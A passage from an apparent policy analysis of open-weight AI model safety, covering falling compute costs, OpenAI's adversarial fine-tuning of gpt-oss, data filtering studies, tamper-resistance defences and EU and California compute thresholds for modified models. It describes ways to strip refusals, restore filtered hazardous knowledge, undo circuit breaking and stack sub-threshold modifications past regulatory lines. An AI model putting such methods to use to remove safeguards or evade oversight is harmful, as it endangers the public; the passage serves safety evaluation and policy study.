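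This ceiling should reassure a certifier only if the available teacher models are too weak to be dangerous, and in 2025 OpenAI was no longer willing to assume that of ChatGPT Agent. Closed models usually refuse dangerous questions, so someone modifying an open model would find it harder to copy dangerous abilities from them than programming skill. But the ceiling may still be well above the certificate's limit.

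### The falling price of a given capability

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. A training run that only a large company can afford when a certifier examines a model may be within a small company's budget two years later. Researchers disagree widely about the rate, so the table applies four estimates of it to the $8.3 million of chip time for K2.5's pretraining.

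| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $2.8 million | $930,000 |
| 6 times | $1.4 million | $230,000 |
| 16 times | $520,000 | $33,000 |
| 60 times | $140,000 | $2,300 |

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated 6 using scores that combine many benchmarks.

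The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then estimated how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level was falling. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was nearly 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

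Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered only pretraining, so it left out the gains from reasoning training and other fine-tuning. Scher included those gains, as well as distilled models, without adding the teacher's compute. He was measuring how little compute others need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. That is the more relevant measure for an open-weight certificate, since modifiers don't need to be first. His results don't show that others could have reached the same capability without the earlier models.

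Scher's method also has weaknesses that push the figure up. Newer models often think for longer before they answer, so part of the apparent fall in training compute comes from extra computation at run time. Their developers may also have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. The results for individual performance levels ranged from a fall of about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000 times, which reflects how few models determined each one.

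A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the method overestimated the rate, but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

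The lower estimates are also uncertain. The figure of 6 depends on how scores rise with compute, which Ho and colleagues estimated from just 12 Llama models. When they tried a method like Scher's, they got a median of 10 and a range from 2 to 400. Epoch AI's article reviews this work and gives a guess of about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ten seems a reasonable central figure, but if it is wrong by a factor of three, a certifier who relies on it will misjudge the compute needed two years later by a factor of nine.

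The falling price of AI services would be a poor substitute, because it also reflects cheaper hardware, competition and smaller models that developers train for longer to make them cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly falls in the price of a given capability by a factor of 9 to 900. For open-weight models, after adjusting for hardware, the algorithmic part of the fall was only a factor of about 3.2 a year.

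Modifiers with small budgets may not benefit from the full rate, because some algorithms save more compute in larger runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise says that many recent improvements help only those with enough compute to exploit them. Better training data, which Epoch AI considers at least as important, needn't have this limitation.

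A third party may also lack the methods of the best developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while the improvements all developers share account for a factor of only 7.5. Some of the most efficient methods are evidently private, which slows their spread. But the paper also finds that technical progress has had its largest effects on models below the frontier, where most modifiers would be working.

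*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if compute requirements keep falling, small groups could eventually train dangerous models on computers that nobody monitors. A certificate for any one open-weight model would then matter less, because people could build an equally capable model without starting from that one. Until then, starting from a released model saves most of the compute needed to train one from scratch, and the compute still needed to modify it falls every year.

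### More computation at run time

A modifier can also improve a model's results without training it, by letting it reason for longer, make more attempts or work inside better software. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, GPT-3.5 with a search program called LATS scored higher on programming than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, though GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times more compute to train. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

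DeepMind's AlphaCode shows a similar trade-off between training and run-time compute. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidate programs per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. Writing a thousand times more programs made up for using about 100 times less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute at run time can usually replace about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and programming, they put the upper limit at 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, which requires 100,000 to a million times more compute at run time to replace.

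These multiples apply to a very small cost per answer. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Even if the chips run at a tenth of their training speed, that answer costs about a cent, and a thousand attempts cost around $9. Someone who wants one working result can easily afford this, but a company with millions of users can't afford it for all of them. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working attacks on software for about $24 per attack.

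A certifier can measure these gains before release because they require no change to the weights, but the certifier has to decide how many attempts and how much supporting software to allow.

Run-time computation can also produce training data. In the self-written puzzle example from Davidson and colleagues' survey, the model proposed many solutions, a computer ran them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked. A modifier who does this runs the extra attempts once, and the derivative is then more likely to succeed on its first try.

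## Are dangerous abilities cheaper to add than general intelligence?

A safety certificate usually covers a few specific hazards, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A derivative could outgrow its certificate in one of these areas while hardly improving overall. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If fine-tuning raised a model's virology score from 40% to 80% and changed nothing else, its MMLU average would rise by only 0.7 points. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a detectable general improvement takes about 14% more compute, but a certifier can't assume that a dangerous improvement in one subject takes as much.

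In a study from August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a capable open-weight model as dangerous as possible. In another study from that month, a different group trained small models on data without hazardous biology text, then tried to add the missing knowledge.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below OpenAI's High level there and they doubted that a little more training would raise it to that level.

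They mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In biology, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it practice problems, some about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

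The researchers mainly compared their results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both areas. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They also compared the biology results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), without fine-tuning them.

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
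|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below both |

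The released model refused often only on Gryphon Free Response, where it scored zero, so fewer refusals can't explain much of the improvement on the other three tests. Since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to fewer refusals and the web browser, the browser is probably the main cause on those three. The released gpt-oss could already browse, though less well, so someone modifying it could get some of that gain without training.

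The extra biology training seems to have contributed least. The researchers wrote practice material specifically for debugging laboratory procedures, but the model still fell short of the experts. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help either.

Hacking ability improved even less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports in its model card that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested longer attacks on five simulated networks, where every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

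SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, gave the fine-tuned model four further tests. Wallace and colleagues report that on average it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High therefore rests on a gap with o3 that was clearer in OpenAI's own tests than in SecureBio's.

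### Why hacking hardly improved

Removing refusals and browsing the web both helped in biology but were of little or no use in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try browsing in 74% of cases, and it found information that helped in only 4%.

Gpt-oss failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up too early on approaches that were working. These problems had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so a few hundred hacking exercises did little to make it a better agent.

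They also tried distillation, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, but it didn't help. None of the methods they tried added more than four percentage points.

To find out how far repeated attempts could take the model, they adjusted the usual formula for pass@k, which assumes that attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If α is 1, the formula is the ordinary one for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. From their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for security flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before reaching that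 number.

### What outside reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and counted eight as implemented, including five of the six it considered urgent. OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

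The gap may have been small. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. It later added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. The finding therefore depends heavily on one skill, debugging laboratory procedures, and a derivative that improved only at that skill might undermine it.

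The review had limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or what someone with more resources could do by modifying the model. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights. The start-up would be applying Cursor's approach to biology, and it need not intend any harm.

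The study also left out continued pretraining, which Cursor used before its reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that restoring the hazardous text OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's abilities further.

OpenAI's other argument for release was that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself. That supports releasing the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release standing out.

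In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard a moving target. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. It is unclear whether any developer has published such a test for an open-weight model released in 2026. It would be more informative than OpenAI's test, because someone modifying a stronger base model would need to add less capability.

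### Models that never read the hazardous text

OpenAI was working with a model that already knew a lot of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model would be harder to make dangerous if it had never learned the relevant biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full training data for some models, and for others they first removed documents that appeared to concern hazardous biology.

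The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more keywords from a list. This was about 8% of the main training data, and much of it was harmless. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the models trained on the filtered data did as well as the others on subjects outside biology.

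O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge safely by using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

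The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects. They went through the collection twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens and 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The filtered models' scores stayed low throughout.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. These models did about as well as the filtered ones until someone trained them further. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons soon restored their hazardous knowledge, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden the knowledge, so a little training could bring it out, whereas anyone modifying the filtered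 models had to teach it to them.

The filtered models could still read and use a scientific text, which left them with a different weakness. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

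O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a project that draws on dozens of papers, since a novice may not know which matter or how they fit together.

O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing incorrect biology into the training data, but that didn't help either, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

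These were weak models by current standards, and the researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. A stronger model may learn more from the same documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### Why filtering made little difference to gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several general biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut this way. After training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology.

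Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering and suggest that the results depend on how developers filter. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the general biology text. A model trained on 50 mentions of a fact instead of 100 will probably still learn it, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on almost no text about the subject. The two results are compatible if filtering works only when it removes nearly all the relevant text.

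Wallace and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same comparison. If having half as much biology text made so little difference, a modifier may not gain much by putting it back. That may be true of general biology, but the argument is weaker for the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed entirely.

Filtering also doesn't suit every hazard. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when developers remove text about an entire scientific field, and less well for niche topics. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, since neither requires special knowledge. Nobody knows how well it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders learn from much the same material. Removing everything useful to attackers would also make the model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

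### Newer defences against tampering

Most other defences try to make a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier defences of this kind consistently failed within several hundred training steps, and often sooner.

*A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the data, the training method and the number of steps, and who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good at other things. A defence against this attacker succeeds if it keeps the model from learning harmful answers, or if it makes the model lose its general ability when it does learn them. The paper concludes that the defences erode as the attacker keeps training. This is a serious problem because anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

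*Gradient Immunity* (August 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by locking a small part of the weights that matters for safety, for example by encrypting it, and letting users train the rest. It assumes that nobody will delete, replace or retrain the locked part, because this would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be enough to stop people from weakening the safeguards by accident, but it is a poor assumption about the determined attacker OpenAI had in mind, who has a million dollars or more to spend. A model with a locked part also isn't fully open-weight, since users can't freely alter all of it.

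Both papers are about whether a model will comply with harmful requests, so better defences of this kind would strengthen safeguard certificates but not inability certificates.

### Knowledge and skill

A model can lack a fact because a few documents were missing from its training data. A developer can withhold those documents, and someone else can later train the model on them or paste them into the prompt. But a model learns to plan long tasks, use tools and recover from mistakes through practice on all kinds of work, so a developer can't withhold these skills without making the model less useful for nearly everything.

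The results for gpt-oss fit this division. Biology scores rose mostly because the model stopped refusing and could look things up. Hacking scores barely rose because the model was failing at long tasks in general.

Debugging a laboratory procedure falls somewhere in between. It takes both reasoning and practical experience that scientists seldom write down. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that its expert writers had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online. Someone modifying a model can't train it on text that doesn't exist, and giving it a web browser won't help. This may be the main reason gpt-oss remained below the experts, and it would limit other models too, at least until someone collects such experience or a model can work it out from general principles.

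Planning may still be teachable, despite the failure to improve hacking. Cursor did something close to this with K2.5, on a far larger budget. Wallace and colleagues also describe their training data as small and incomplete. It included many code-breaking exercises, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software.

### How little compute is enough?

The studies cover a very wide range of budgets. The dollar figures again assume $2 per chip-hour.

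| Method | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a relevant passage in a filtered model's prompt | Almost none | The model could use the information |
| Fine-tune a filtered model on 300 million tokens of related text | 34 chip-hours, about $70 | Biology scores stayed low |
| Fine-tune gpt-oss for biology and hacking | Assumed budget of at least $1 million | Large biology gains on some tests, little gain in hacking, below High |
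| Train K2.5 for programming (Composer 2) | About $25 million | Much better at long programming tasks |

OpenAI assumed an attacker might have $1 million and left estimating the real cost of such fine-tuning for later, so the study doesn't show how cheaply someone could get the same biology gains. The assumed budget is generous. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and $1 million would pay for about a quarter of that. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for all of it.

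The $70 attack that failed on the filtered models used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so its failure isn't good evidence that a narrow ability needs a lot of compute. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 47 billion tokens. Training a filtered model on that much text would take about 8.5% of the original compute and cost around $2,700 for a model of this size. Much of the removed text was harmless, so a modifier might need far less. For a larger model, the cost would rise with the number of parameters in use but would still be small next to OpenAI's assumed budget.

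Getting the right text could cost much more than training on it. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, nearly 3,000 times as much as the training run that used the biology documents. O'Brien and colleagues think that a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that text about real weapons would be harder to obtain than these harmless substitutes. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a collection relates to the danger of the resulting model.

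The claim that narrow hazards need little compute is therefore plausible for knowledge, as long as the modifier has the text and the model is already good enough to use it. Adding the right facts doesn't make a weak model strong, so the greater risk is a strong model that lacks only some specialised facts, which a modifier could add with little compute. More open-weight models will fit that description as their general capability improves.

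Neither study supports the claim for hacking. The largest risk to a cybersecurity certificate may come from companies that train models for ordinary programming and have no interest in cyberattacks. For example, Cursor's training improved K2.5 at the same kind of long command-line work that gpt-oss kept getting wrong.

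## Where do laws draw the line between a derivative and a new model?

A law on AI models has to settle whether the developer who published the weights or the modifier who changed them is responsible for the modified model. Legislators and regulators have mostly decided this by how much compute the modifier used for training. They have set the threshold so high that nearly all modifiers fall below it.

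### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would then have become a developer with the same duties as the original developer. At the rental price used earlier ($2 per chip-hour), 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $42 million, so the compute test would have been harder to meet than the dollar test.

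Below that line, the bill was meant to leave responsibility with the original developer. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol, including tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as fine-tuning, removing safeguards or adding tools. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer couldn't release the model. For an open-weight model, meeting these requirements would have taken something like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

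Open-source developers objected that they would be held responsible for models they couldn't monitor or recall. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that no developer can predict every use of a model. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future Society as supporters. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only developers who spent over $100 million on a model, and that they had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. In August 2024 he added the $10 million test to reassure companies that fine-tune open models.

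The final wording didn't quite do what he intended. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $200 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The drafters probably meant to count such copies as derivatives, since even unmodified copies qualified, and the original developer had to consider modifications at any price in its tests.

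Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

### Europe's one-third rule

In the EU, most duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but the AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens in principle only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission based this test on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after someone overhauls it to change its performance, purpose or type.

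Such changes are hard to measure, so the European Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. It's unclear what happens if a modification that uses little compute produces a large gain in capability. The Commission's guidelines call the fraction "indicative" and require case-by-case judgement, but its FAQ states it as a rule without qualification.

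The line applies only to third parties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the April 2025 draft, notes that the fraction stayed the same but the final text made this restriction explicit. If the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage. Moonshot roughly doubled the pretraining compute between Kimi K2 and K2.5, yet K2.5 may not count as a new model under this rule. A third party that did the same would have used about three times the compute needed to cross the line.

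A modifier may not know how much compute went into the original. If they can't estimate it either, they use a fixed amount instead:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

### What counts as training compute

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. This seems to leave out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which is at least a quarter of the total.

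For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private training data with another model, even for samples the developer discarded. The developer can leave out the compute for evaluations, failed experiments, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of reward models (which score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning). It can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

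Compute estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a modifier who reports using 30% of the original compute might actually have used 39%, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the estimation rules.

### What happens when a modifier crosses the line

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only what the modifier added. A modifier based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. Modifiers who publish the derivative under a free and open-source licence don't need the technical documentation or the representative. None of these duties requires the modifier to test whether the derivative is dangerous.

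Safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. If the base had systemic risk and the modifier crosses the one-third line, the Commission presumes that the derivative has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, so a derivative can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total even if its base didn't. This applies to Composer 2, which by Cursor's figures used about nine times the compute needed to cross the one-third line.

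The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't seem to have changed the rule since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July review by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, and mentions no change for those who modify models. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same 10²³ FLOP threshold as the July 2025 text.

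### Why a third?

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. The modifier will probably have used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. If the base model had systemic risk, its original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. The Commission cites no experiment showing that a third is a better threshold than a tenth or a half.

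It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount to treat models of different sizes equally. Training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a model with more parameters, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner than modifiers of small ones.

The drawback is that the threshold rises with the base model's compute. For a base trained with 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, it is 5 × 10²² FLOP, or about $70,000 in chip rental. For a base trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $46 million. A modifier can therefore add more to a more capable base without becoming a provider, even though additions to a strong model are the most likely to be dangerous. SB 1047 instead fixed the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the base model's size.

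The Commission's reasoning also implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and so should allow for them in its own risk assessment, but this is doubtful. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues write that they know of no technique for limiting in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and are sceptical that researchers will develop one soon.

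In some cases, nobody has to assess the risk. Suppose a developer trains a base with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The derivative's total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold. But the modifier isn't a provider, because it added only 31% of the base's compute, and the original developer didn't make the derivative. The same can happen with any base between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute, but it would still need a provider to hold responsible.

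### American rules since SB 1047

A year after his veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

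Adding fine-tuning compute to the base model's closes a gap in SB 1047, whose fine-tuning test applied only if the base was already a covered model. If a modifier adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a base trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the derivative a frontier model under SB 53. But if the base is already above 10²⁶ FLOP, even a $10 fine-tuning run produces another model above the threshold, so it matters whom the law treats as that model's developer.

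For most open-weight models, the threshold is too high to matter. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times its estimated pretraining compute to reach it.

The bill version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower than SB 53 in one respect. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer could argue that harm from a derivative was the modifier's doing and not a probable consequence of releasing the base model. It is unclear whether RAISE or Illinois' SB 315 adds a modifier's compute to the original developer's, or whether California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, has any rule for modified models.

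In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. White House officials told AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the reviews wouldn't cover open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the White House hadn't published the framework for the reviews at the time.

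If the report is right, the programme will produce no findings about open-weight models, so a derivative will have no findings to outgrow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a flexible approach, saying that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption.

### Testing the lines on one model

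If a base model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the estimate for K2.5, the EU's threshold for a modifier is 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier could use a method that takes 1% of the original training compute and has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, meaning it improves the model as much as training with five times the compute would. Those figures are in line with the low-compute methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey. The modifier would use 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

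A developer would have needed five times the base model's compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to get the same improvement through ordinary training. That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the derivative's official total is only 3.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison holds only for the skills that the method improves, though those could be the ones a certifier worries about.

Larger runs can also stay below the line. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. They estimate that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The table applies this share and others from earlier cases to the same 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP base.

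| Modification | Share of the base's compute | Added compute | Chip rental | Compared with the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 | 1% | 3 × 10²² FLOP | $42,000 | 33 times below |
| Continued pretraining, in the same proportion as Minerva | 10% | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | $420,000 | 3.3 times below |
| RL, in the same proportion as R1-Zero | 20% | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | $830,000 | 1.7 times below |
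| Continued pretraining and RL, in the same proportion as Composer 2 | 300% | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $12.5 million | 9 times above |

The attacker with a million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss would also stay below the threshold, using about a quarter of the original compute. Someone who trained one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on all the text that had been filtered out would use about 8.5%. Attackers wouldn't file documents with EU regulators anyway, so the threshold matters more for well-meaning companies and researchers who publish their models.

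If the modifier couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the EU's fallback would lower the line 30-fold to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the 1% run would be only just below it. The fallback will seldom apply to open-weight models, because anyone can count a released model's parameters and developers often publish the number of training tokens.

Neither California's SB 1047 nor its SB 53 would apply to any of these derivatives. The base model is far below SB 1047's threshold for a covered model. A modifier would have to add 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of around $135 million, to reach SB 53's threshold for total compute.

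### Modifiers who build on each other's work

People often fine-tune models that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Suppose each modifier in a series adds slightly less than a third of the compute behind the model they downloaded. The total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time:

total after n modifiers ≈ base × (4/3)ⁿ

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, total training compute reaches about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four modifiers and 1.26 × 10²⁵ after five. The fifth derivative is above the systemic-risk threshold, but none of the modifiers has become a provider.

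The result depends on what "the original model" means for the second and later modifiers. If it always means the first release, each of them can add just under 10²⁴ FLOP, and it takes eight to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines don't settle which reading is right. Either way, the Commission looks at each modifier's contribution separately, so it can miss a large change that adds up across several modifiers.

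SB 1047 had a similar weakness, since each modifier could use up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a developer, but the original developer was meant to remain responsible for the derivatives. SB 53's running total handles successive modifiers better, but only if each one knows how much compute the earlier ones used. A modifier who downloads an anonymous derivative from a hosting site may have no way to find out.

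### Training data from a stronger model

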